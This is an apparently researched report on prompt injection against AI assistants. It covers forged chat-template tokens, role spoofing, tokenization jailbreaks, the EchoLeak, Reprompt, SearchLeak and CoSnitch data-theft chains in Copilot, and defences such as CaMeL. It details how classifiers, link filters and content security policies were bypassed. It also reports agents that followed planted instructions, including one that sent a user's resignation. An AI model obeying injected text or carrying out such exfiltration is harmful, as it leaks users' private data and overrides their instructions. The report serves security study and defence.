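An attacker who can't edit the file can type the text of a reserved marker and hope that the tokenizer treats it as real. Suppose a stranger's email to Ana contains the exact characters of the marker that opens a user's turn, followed by a request. If her assistant encodes the email the same way as its own template, the tokenizer converts those characters to the marker's reserved number. The model then receives the same input as if Ana had started a new message.

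The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared this to SQL injection. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, shows the problem and the fix with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. By default, its tokenizer turns the typed marker for the assistant's turn into the reserved number 32001, but with a different setting it encodes the same characters as six ordinary tokens. The fix is to use that setting for all outside text and let only the template insert reserved numbers. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes the same principle, with markers that exist only as numbers, so users cannot type them.

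The setting is off by default in Hugging Face's widely used tokenizer library. OpenAI's stricter library raises an error if ordinary text contains a reserved marker, according to the copy of its source code that GeneNetwork hosts. In *Token Injection Crashing LLM Inference With Special Tokens*, a talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe, Ding and Xu (2025) estimated that almost no open-source model uses the Hugging Face setting.

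The setting also misses some markers in many models. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested 256 tokenizers from popular open-weight chat models, and all of them turned typed markers into reserved numbers. With the setting switched on, 56.6% still did so for at least one marker. The setting covers only tokens that the model's publisher has labelled as special, and many publishers haven't labelled the markers around tool calls and tool results. Those markers are especially important for an assistant like Ana's, which reads strangers' emails through a tool.

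Yang and colleagues close the gap with a separate encoder for outside text, from which they remove every reserved marker. If $C$ is the set of reserved numbers and $E(t)$ is the set of numbers that this encoder produces from a text $t$, then

$$E(t) \cap C = \emptyset \quad \text{for every } t$$

Nothing an attacker types can produce a reserved number, and few defences against prompt injection offer this kind of guarantee. Deleting the markers' text from messages can also keep the markers from the model, but it corrupts legitimate messages, such as a programmer's question about how a message template works.

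### How much the reserved number matters

In *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026), Zhan, Song and colleagues measured what an attacker gains from the reserved numbers. They put a forged system message into a tool result and encoded its markers in two ways, keeping the text identical. An attack counted as successful if the model called the attacker's tool.

| Model | Markers as reserved numbers | Markers as ordinary tokens |
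|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 39.7% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 85.0% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 75.3% |

Encoding the markers as ordinary tokens makes the input longer, which could itself have affected the results. The researchers therefore added the same number of tokens elsewhere while keeping the reserved markers, and success rates changed by less than two points. They attribute the reserved markers' effect to the later stages of training, where these markers appear only at real changes of speaker, so the model learns to treat them as a sign that new instructions are coming. Qwen3 seems to infer from the text alone that a new turn has begun. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning before it acted, the success rate with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8%.

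Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect at first. A forged user turn succeeded 99.9% of the time with reserved numbers and 92.8% without them. But their system prompt only described the task, and the models were so easy to mislead that the same instruction worked 62.5% of the time with no marker. They then added a sentence telling the model to treat the user's message as data. On Llama 3.1 8B, the plain instruction now worked only 4.1% of the time, while the forged turn worked 98.3% of the time with reserved numbers and 50.0% without them. Removing the reserved numbers is therefore most valuable in applications that already resist plain injections.

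The repair has limits even there. In one of the tests by Yang and colleagues, it raised the average success rate of forged system messages from 46.9% to 68.0%, because the marker's text remained, now inside the user's turn. Zhan and colleagues also let an attacker search through more than 100 alternative spellings of the markers for each model. The best spelling's success rate came within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of the rate without any defence. On three of the four models, that spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token that the model represents similarly.

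### Imitation markers and commercial models

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested whether forged markers work on commercial models when they arrive only as ordinary text. They gave an assistant a harmless task, such as adding a meeting from an email to a calendar, and planted a different harmless task in the material it read. The planted task imitated both the markers and the style of a user's message. Every model tested carried out the planted task more than 95% of the time, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so 72.5% of the time.

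The tests also included malicious tasks from AgentDojo. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of these when the user asked for them and 29.7% when they arrived in a tool result with imitation markers. It refused most of them in both cases, but it gave forged user messages about as much authority as real ones.

Edelman and colleagues used their own test environments instead of a finished product, and let the attacker insert any text into a tool result, without the filtering a real tool might apply. These differences may explain why their results seem to conflict with the 720 failed injections against Anthropic's coding agent, some of which also targeted Opus 5. Their results are better evidence about how the model identifies speakers than about how often an attack on the product would work.

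A model could identify the speaker correctly by looking back to the last reserved marker, which even a two-layer network can do, according to Edelman and colleagues. In ordinary training data, however, a passage's style and surrounding text predict the speaker almost as well, so training does little to push the model toward the reliable method. In a small-scale experiment, training a model to ignore misleading style made it more vulnerable to imitation markers. The researchers suggest using probes to catch tool output that the model internally treats as a user's message.

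### Markers that crash the server

Typed markers can also crash the software that runs the model. OSV's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* (2026) describes a flaw in vLLM, a popular program for serving models to many users. If a message contained the text of the marker for an image but no image was attached, vLLM counted an image, looked for its data and crashed when it found none. One message could interrupt the service for everyone on the same server.

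Ding and Xu found similar crashes in other serving programs and on cloud platforms. Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA fixed their services, but the developers of another program, MLX, replied that the crash wasn't a vulnerability. Ding and Xu also listed vLLM as fixed in 2025, but OSV lists every version from 0.6.1 up to 0.20.0 as affected. They then looked for ways to read or alter other users' conversations and found none, although they tested only from the outside.

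### One string, many splits

Another attack changes how the text is divided into tokens, without altering the text or the vocabulary file. The small vocabulary above allows three ways to split "cats": "cat" and "s"; "c", "at" and "s"; or four single letters. All three decode to the same word, but the tokenizer always produces the first. If each of 20 words in a message can be split in three ways, the message has $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, possible splits. In an example from Geh and colleagues, Llama 3's tokenizer normally splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but "peng" and "uin" would be equally valid.

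Models still understand text fairly well when it is split into tokens in unusual ways. Geh and colleagues gave three small models a short multiple-choice quiz, and accuracy fell only gradually as the splits moved further from the normal one. Refusals were less robust, and a search program found splits that made models answer harmful requests they would usually refuse, with the wording unchanged. Llama 3's average score on one benchmark rose from 0.02 to 0.28, on a 0-to-1 scale of how fully a model answers such requests.

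Geh and colleagues say this happens because the model learned to understand many ways of splitting text into tokens during pre-training, but its safety training used only the normal ones. Other researchers explain jailbreaks in Zulu in much the same way.

This attack requires a way to send the model token numbers directly, and the search needs access to the model's probabilities. An ordinary chat window provides neither. A service can block the attack by accepting only text, or by decoding the input and re-encoding it. But people can also cause unusual splits by misspelling words. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) found no deliberately broken-up words in 30,000 examples of safety training data. A filter and a model with different tokenizers can also split the same string differently. This mismatch is relevant to attacks such as *TokenBreak* (2025), which alters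 text to get it past a filter.

### Where the fault lies

NVIDIA's altered-vocabulary attack exploits an ordinary file-permission flaw, or a supply-chain flaw if the victim downloads the file already altered. The attack changes what the model reads, but it isn't a runtime-level threat in the sense used here because the attacker sends no hostile input. Testing a clean copy of the model with jailbreaks wouldn't show whether the copy in use has the right vocabulary.

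Serving software has a bug if it converts control markers typed by a user into reserved token numbers, or if it crashes because an image is missing. Attackers trigger both bugs through input, so they are runtime-level threats, but developers can fix them without retraining the model. The model itself has a weakness if it obeys an imitation marker that the software correctly encoded as plain text, or if it answers a harmful request because the text was split into tokens in an unusual way. A service that accepts token numbers from untrusted users makes the second weakness much easier to exploit.

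## Data theft through tools: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a company's private data by sending one email to an employee who used Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. Aim named the attack EchoLeak, and Microsoft listed it as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

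EchoLeak began as an indirect prompt injection, but it also needed several faults in the software around the model to steal data. The fullest account is *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* by Ravia (2025), the head of Aim's research team. A later paper by Reddy and Gujral (2025), *EchoLeak*, analyses the attack from public material without reproducing it. Nearly all the technical detail therefore comes from Aim, which sells protection against such attacks.

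### How the email got next to private files

When an employee asks Copilot a question, the software searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context. Outsiders can't use Copilot, but they can email an employee, and the application put their messages in the same context as the company's own files with no boundary between them.

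The attacker still needed the search to pick the email. Ravia assumes that Copilot's search works like many others, which turn each passage into a vector (a list of numbers) and retrieve the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's. The usual measure for two vectors $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A short email has a single vector, so only a narrow range of questions would retrieve it. Aim wrote a very long email, which the search would split into many passages, and repeated the instructions under headings on different office topics. A question about any of those topics could then bring in the attacker's text. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from retrieved passages.

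He also considered a subtler method, adding random characters to a text. This barely affects a language model's understanding of the text but can move the text's vector a long way. With one of OpenAI's retrieval models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than that between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. Aim couldn't exploit this because it didn't know which retrieval model Copilot used. The headings worked for various topics, although Ravia doesn't give a success rate.

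The employee has to ask Copilot something for EchoLeak to work, although Aim calls it a "zero-click" attack. Goldman's (2025) Fortune article, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background, which would make the question unnecessary. In Ravia's more specific account, the email enters the context when Copilot retrieves it to answer a question.

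### A missed detection and a hijacked model

Microsoft used guard classifiers meant to stop injections before they reached the model. Aim got past them by phrasing the email as instructions to the employee, with no mention of an AI or an assistant. Ravia attributes the failure to a shortage of realistic training examples. More examples would probably help, but office email is full of instructions to the recipient, and a classifier that blocked them all would make Copilot useless for email.

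The model then followed the email's instructions to find the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to a program with few privileges getting a more privileged program to open a file for it. In this attack, an outsider with no access to the company's files used Copilot, which had the employee's access.

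Aim Security's customer FAQ, *EchoLeak*, lists what could leak: the chat history, anything Copilot had fetched, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attack could reach only what was in the model's context, so a single question wouldn't have exposed the whole mailbox.

### From a link to an automatic request

Ana's assistant can send email, which gives a thief an obvious way to get data out. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, according to Reddy and Gujral, so Aim used the displayed answer instead. When a browser opens a web address, the server can record the whole address, including any text added at the end. If the added text is a password, the server's owner can read it in the log.

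Aim's first version put such an address in a link. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a notation in which a link's address usually follows its text. Microsoft's software removed external links written that way, but it didn't recognise another Markdown form that puts the address on a separate line. The link appeared in the answer, and the theft succeeded if the employee clicked it.

An image made the click unnecessary because browsers load images automatically. The same alternative notation got the image past Microsoft's filter, but Copilot's web page had a *content security policy*, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, so the browser didn't request the image.

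Aim therefore looked for an approved site that would pass the request on. It found a SharePoint address that fetched content from any server, but this worked only if the employee first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. It then found a Teams address that did the same without an invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams then requested the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data.

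The email also contained an instruction to the model not to cite it, so the employee would have seen no reference to the outsider's message and, at most, a broken image in the answer.

| Step | What failed | Where the fault lay | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search retrieves the email beside private files | Separation of outside and internal material | Application | Options to exclude outside messages in some contexts |
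| Classifier passes the email | Detection of injections | Guard classifier | Not specified |
| Model follows the email | Ranking of instructions by source | Model | Not specified |
| Answer contains an external link or image | Removal of external addresses | Application | Removal of reference-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content |
| Teams passes on the browser's request | Limits on where the page can send data | Application | Not specified |
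| Answer doesn't cite the email | Citation of sources, which the application left to the model | Model and application | Not specified |

The two changes in the last column come from Reddy and Gujral, who report them second-hand. The second change alone can't have fixed the vulnerability, because a model can write a link from a description even if the email contains no link. In its advisory, copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft says only that it has fully mitigated the vulnerability and that users need to do nothing.

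The model and classifier failures were what this report calls runtime-level, while most of the others were application-level. Any one of several application fixes could have prevented the automatic theft, even with the model still hijacked. For instance, if Teams had refused to fetch outside addresses, Aim would have had only the versions of the attack that needed a click or an accepted invitation.

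In their list of defences, Reddy and Gujral expect that a strict policy on where the page can load content would stop the automatic theft, but that separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt wouldn't be enough. They base this on reasoning and ran no experiments. Elsewhere they write that EchoLeak would fail under a rule that keeps outside material out of answers by default, but their list doesn't credit such a rule with stopping the theft.

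### Five months to a fix, and no known victims

Aim spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked, and reported the attack to Microsoft in January 2025. The CVE number was reserved on 9 April (GCVE, 2025). Microsoft tried a first fix that month, found related problems in May, and then deployed a full fix on its own servers. Microsoft and Aim publicly disclosed the attack on 11 June.

Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side". He attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

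No customer is known to have lost data. Microsoft told Fortune that its customers were unaffected, and its advisory lists the flaw as not exploited. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation on 14 June. These statements may not be independent. Microsoft was well placed to check, because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service, but it didn't explain how it checked in its statement or its advisory. Microsoft's severity score for EchoLeak, 9.3 out of 10, reflects what an attacker could have done with it.

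Aim has given conflicting answers about whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack, but on its customer page, Aim says organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. If that option was available before the fix and worked as described, companies that used it would have been protected from the attack, and the default setting was part of the problem.

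### Three more ways to attack Copilot

Willison, in a post also called *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, considers EchoLeak an extended version of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. He calls the combination that makes them possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Ravia calls EchoLeak a first in a narrower sense, because earlier attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious page or could steal only certain data, and EchoLeak had neither limitation.

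Blocking one route for sending data out leaves the rest of the trifecta in place. In 2026 the data security company Varonis published three more attacks on versions of Copilot, each of which could start with one click on a genuine Microsoft link.

Reprompt, an attack Varonis disclosed in January, targeted Copilot Personal, the consumer version. A link to Copilot could contain a prompt, which Copilot ran when the page opened, as if the user had typed it. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) shows how such a prompt made Copilot send data out by opening web addresses itself.

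Copilot had protections against this. It usually opened an address only if given a reason, so Taler presented the request as a puzzle. It also removed sensitive data from addresses, but only in the first request. When Taler's prompt told it to do every action twice, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the first request but included it in the second. Based on this behaviour, Taler suspects that Microsoft limited the check for speed.

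The attacker's server could also answer each request with a new instruction. Taler used this to collect a user's name, then their location, then a summary of their last conversation. A security tool that inspected only the original link would have missed the later instructions. The exchange continued after the user closed the tab. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which didn't affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

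Varonis then found that a similar link worked in the business version's search page, which can search a user's email, calendar and company files. Microsoft published this vulnerability, called **SearchLeak**, as CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June, according to The Next Web. Varonis's *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how the prompt made Copilot find an email and put its subject line into the address of an image. Subject lines often contain security codes, as the one in Varonis's demonstration did.

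Microsoft's software converted finished answers to plain text so that the browser wouldn't load images in them. But the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, and requested the image before the conversion. The content security policy should have blocked that request, but it allowed requests to Bing, and Bing's image search fetches any address it receives. Bing therefore passed the data to the attacker, as Teams had in EchoLeak.

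**CoSnitch** (CVE-2026-24301) again affected Copilot Personal. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), a prompt in a link now only filled in the text box, and the user had to press Enter to run it. However, an undocumented setting in the link made the prompt run automatically. The researchers learned of the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why prompts could not run automatically. Chatbots can invent such details, but the setting worked when the researchers tried it.

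The prompt could make Copilot search services the user had connected to it, such as Gmail and Google Drive. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. It then encoded the stolen text and sent it out by opening a web address, as in Reprompt. The browser's content security policy doesn't cover requests from Copilot's own servers.

The second part of CoSnitch was a conventional indirect injection. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a malicious web page, hidden text on the page could add an instruction to Copilot's permanent memory. The instruction then affected later conversations, even after a password change, until the user deleted it. Varonis showed that a planted memory could make Copilot describe a known software vulnerability as harmless.

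| | EchoLeak | Reprompt | SearchLeak | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the attacker's text arrived | Retrieved email | Prompt in a link | Prompt in a link | Prompt in a link, or a web page |
| What the user did | Asked a question | Clicked | Clicked | Clicked, or asked for a summary |
| How data left | Image request through Teams | Copilot's own web requests | Image request through Bing | Copilot's own web requests |
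| Fixed by | May 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 |

This attack differs from EchoLeak mainly in how the attacker's prompt reaches Copilot. Ana's pasted email showed that a stranger's words can end up in the user's message, and these links put them there automatically. Because the prompt arrives in the channel reserved for the user, even a model that ranked its channels perfectly would give it the user's authority, so better training on whom to obey can't fully fix the problem. The application has to stop links from submitting prompts on the user's behalf, for example by requiring the user to read the prompt and press Enter, though this protects only people who read it carefully.

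Varonis points out that the timing error and the misuse of Bing, which let the data out, belong to classes of web bug that are many years old. The prompt in the link made them useful by letting an attacker control what Copilot wrote on the page. About a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, an attacker could still use another approved Microsoft service to send data to an outside server. This suggests that Microsoft had fixed the route through Teams without checking every other site on the approved list, though it hasn't published enough detail to be sure.

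Microsoft has also patched another set of flaws that Johann Rehberger found in the business and consumer versions of Copilot. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes how data leaked through a preview of HTML (web page code) and how instructions persisted in Copilot's memory.

CoSnitch took longer to fix than EchoLeak. Varonis reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft released the patches on 18 August 2026. Microsoft's advisory lists it as not exploited, and Varonis saw no evidence of exploitation. But the advisory credits three people with finding the flaw, only one of them from Varonis, so an attacker could plausibly have found it too.

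### How often an agent follows planted instructions

These cases show that theft was possible, but they don't give the chance that a particular email or link would work. For an attack like EchoLeak, that chance is a product of four probabilities:

$$P(\text{theft}) = P(R)\,P(M \mid R)\,P(F \mid R, M)\,P(O \mid R, M, F)$$

$R$ means that the search retrieves the email, $M$ that the classifier misses it, $F$ that the model follows it, and $O$ that the data has an open route out. A test of an agent's resistance to injection mostly measures $M$ and $F$. Ordinary software can reduce the probability of $O$ to zero for a given route by refusing the request, whatever the model writes.

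For current agents, the most useful measurement is still the Trajectory Labs test, in which none of 720 injections succeeded against Anthropic's coding agent with its automatic safety checks on. The test doesn't give a rate for an office assistant such as Copilot. Edelman and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 29.7% against Opus 5, using a different attack and none of the filters a finished product would have.

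The LLMail-Inject contest came closer to measuring the whole chain, since in some levels contestants first had to get their email retrieved. Its success rate was 1.4%, but it used models from 2024.

### Attempts on the open web

Attackers have started putting injections on public web pages, where any browsing assistant might read them. Google (2026) searched for known types of injection in Common Crawl, a public web archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. The number it classified as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

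Many of the injections Google found were examples quoted in research papers, educational blog posts and security articles, which made real attacks hard to separate out. Most of the rest seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some pages contained instructions for assistants to delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work.

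The 32% is a relative increase, so it doesn't show how common malicious injections are. Townsend reports that Google saw no particularly sophisticated attacks, and that attackers didn't seem to be using methods from published research at scale. Google expects attacks to grow in both number and sophistication. The security company Forcepoint also searched for injections and found the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tooling. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

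For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for prompt injections. Damianakis and Psounis report that the search found over 12,000, or roughly one per 100,000 addresses. A person opening a few pages is unlikely to encounter one, but an assistant that reads thousands of pages a day for many users would encounter some.

The search used 3,963 known phrases and variants, according to trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026). It could miss injections that were disguised or not in English, and the archive contains little from sites that require a login. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound.

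About 51% of the detected injections were in HTTP headers, the information a server sends along with a page. People don't normally see these headers, and an assistant that is given only the page's text doesn't receive them either. So many of the 12,000 injections may never reach a model, even when an assistant visits the page.

Both scans count published text. They don't show whether an assistant read it, followed it or gave away any data, so neither the 32% rise nor the 12,000 injections measures data theft.

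Microsoft has seen companies use the delivery method behind Reprompt and CoSnitch in practice. They placed "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages, and the links behind them contained prompts that tried to plant a recommendation in the assistant's memory. The aim was to promote a product rather than steal data. Microsoft gives a hypothetical example of a finance chief who signs a large contract on the advice of an assistant with a planted memory, but it observed only attempts to plant such memories.

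Neither web scan would have found the EchoLeak email, because it would have been in a private mailbox. Even if it had been on a public page, a search for familiar injection phrases would probably have missed it, since Aim had written it to look like ordinary office instructions.

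## Application design that assumes the model can be hijacked: CaMeL and the Semantic Kernel flaws

Some injections will get past any filter, so developers also have to plan for what happens once the model follows one. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued for this in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

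### Why the SQL fix doesn't carry over

Many security specialists, like NIST, compare prompt injection with SQL injection. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it leads them to expect a complete fix. SQL injection has one because running a command and storing data are different operations in a database, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. If a recruiter uses a model to score CVs and an applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, the model processes that sentence the same way as the recruiter's instructions.

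Developers can mark the CV as untrusted, or train the model to ignore instructions in it. David C thinks such measures make attacks harder but may never stop them completely. He goes slightly too far in saying that a model makes no distinction between instructions and data. Experiments with forged markers showed that role markers can strongly affect which text a model obeys, even if nothing enforces the distinction.

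He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. He advises developers to assume that an attacker who can reach the model can use all its tools, and to limit those tools with ordinary software. He also cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger can't send mail from Ana's account, so her assistant shouldn't be able to while it reads a stranger's email.

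OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) similarly describes prompt injection, like online scams, as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI's remedy for its browser agent relies more on the model, though. The company trained an attacker model to find injections by trial and error, then trained the agent to resist them. In one attack the attacker model found, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. The agent is also supposed to ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as sending an email.

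### Two flaws in Semantic Kernel

*When prompts become shells* (Microsoft, May 2026) describes two flaws in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building agents. In both, the software trusted the model's output, which could let injected text run programs on the computer that hosts the agent.

To demonstrate one of them, Microsoft's researchers built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search tool with the city set to "Paris". The toolkit pasted that word between quotation marks in a line of Python code, then ran the line to pick out matching hotels. Even an ordinary name like "L'Aquila" could break this, because its apostrophe would close the quotation early and Python would try to run the rest as code. An attacker could close the quotation deliberately and add a command after it. The researchers opened the calculator program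 on the host computer this way with a single prompt.

The toolkit's developers had foreseen the danger, so their software rejected code that contained any name on a list of dangerous ones and ran the rest without Python's built-in functions. The researchers got around this with names that weren't on the list. The repaired version relies mainly on a list of permitted operations instead, such as comparisons and arithmetic.

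The other flaw involved a sandbox, an isolated cloud environment where agents can run code. Semantic Kernel had a function that copied files from the sandbox to the host computer. In the .NET version, a programmer had accidentally labelled this function as a tool the model could call. The model could also choose where to save the file, with no check on the location. An injected prompt could therefore get the agent to write a script in the sandbox and copy it to the folder of programs that Windows starts when the user signs in. Microsoft removed the label and added a check on the save location for when developers call the function themselves.

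Developers could fix both flaws by updating the toolkit to version 1.39.4 for Python and 1.71.0 for .NET. The hotel flaw closely resembled SQL injection, because a program had pasted outside text into a command, so it could be repaired in a way that prompt injection can't. The updates don't make the model harder to hijack. An attacker may still get the hotel agent to search for the wrong city, but can no longer use that search to take over the computer.

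Microsoft concludes that developers should treat every tool parameter a model can influence as if an attacker had written it. It also says the model "isn't the issue" because it behaved as designed. That is a fair description of the code execution, but a model that follows instructions planted by an attacker isn't doing what its user wanted.

In June, Microsoft (2026) reported a related problem in AutoGen Studio, another of its tools for building agents. An agent that could browse untrusted pages could also reach privileged services on the same computer, so a web page could reach those services through the agent. Microsoft fixed this during development, before the affected part appeared in a release on PyPI, the main site for Python packages.

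### Six design patterns

Updates like these repair only the flaws that someone has found. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose a more general principle, that an agent should be designed so that untrusted text it has read cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to do this, all of which make the agent less flexible.

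| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A malicious user can influence which listed action it picks |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | The content of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
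| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads untrusted text without tools | The values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before reading outside data | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The action chosen before the removal |

In their example of a fixed plan, an assistant sends today's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add another recipient, but it can change what the boss reads.

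### CaMeL, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, presents CaMeL, a system that combines two of these patterns and adds checks on the data. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The example below follows Willison's 2025 *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

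Ana asks her assistant to find Bob's address in her latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. A *privileged model* receives only this request. Without seeing the email, it writes a short program in a restricted version of Python:

```
message = get_last_email()
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", message)
send_email(to=address, text="See you at tomorrow's meeting")
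```

An ordinary program, the interpreter, then runs these lines one at a time. It fetches the email and passes it to a *quarantined model*, which has no tools and must return an email address. If the email contains an instruction to forward Ana's whole mailbox, the quarantined model may well try to follow it, but it can't send anything. The instruction never reaches the privileged model, so the plan stays the same.

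The attacker can still tamper with the address. Suppose the attacker wrote the email and gave their own address as Bob's. The quarantined model would return that address, and Willison's original two-model design would send the reminder to the attacker. Willison says he hadn't noticed this weakness until he read the CaMeL paper.

CaMeL deals with it by attaching labels to data, which it calls *capabilities*. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, these record where a value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values keeps a record of their sources. If a step $f$ combines the values $v_1$ to $v_n$, then

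$$\text{sources}(f(v_1, \dots, v_n)) = \text{sources}(v_1) \cup \dots \cup \text{sources}(v_n)$$

The address therefore carries the label of the email it came from. Before the last line runs, a *policy*, written as ordinary code, checks the recipient. If Ana already trusts the address, the reminder goes out; otherwise, the software asks her first.

The labels showing who may read a value could also help against an attack like EchoLeak, because a policy could block requests that would send a company's private data to an outside server. But the policy has to cover the request the attacker uses, and Microsoft's developers had overlooked the route through Teams.

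### Security results and lost tasks

AgentDojo, the benchmark most often used to test CaMeL, has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, banking, chat and travel applications. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports a 67% completion rate for CaMeL on this benchmark and attributes many of the failures to a strict policy that treats all untrusted data as equally risky.

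*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent hands work to specialised agents. The tests ran without the policy checks, so the results show only the effect of separating the plan from the data. The table gives the attack success rate over 949 attempts for each model and set-up.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended to messages between agents |
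|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's protection makes agents considerably less useful. On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the strongest models tested, the average drop was 13.4 points. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before anyone has seen it. The researchers had to add descriptions of each tool's output format to make this workable.

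The benchmark can't show any security gain for GPT-5.5, because no attack worked even without CaMeL. Adding CaMeL to that model would mean completing fewer tasks in exchange for protection against attacks outside the benchmark. That could still be worthwhile, since adaptive attacks broke most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Text in the data can't change CaMeL's plan even if the model fails to recognise an attack, which is a stronger guarantee than a low score on a fixed list of attacks.

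The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The summary included an instruction that someone had planted in the applicant database, and the coordinating agent put it all in its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Every agent was running CaMeL correctly, but untrusted data became part of a trusted request when it passed from one agent to the next.

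The researchers fixed this by making agents send instructions and data separately, with an interpreter that keeps tool output out of the instructions. This lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points on average.

### What CaMeL leaves open

If Ana asks for a summary of a stranger's email, CaMeL can guarantee that the assistant produces a summary and does nothing else, but the summary may still be false. Tallam and Miller give the example of a document with a planted line telling the reader to forward the document to an outside address. The assistant may repeat this instruction in its summary, and the user may follow it. CaMeL also assumes the user's request is trustworthy, so it doesn't protect someone who pastes in a malicious prompt.

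Data can also leak without any forbidden call. For example, if a plan repeats a harmless web request as many times as the value of a secret number, the website's owner can learn the number by counting the requests.

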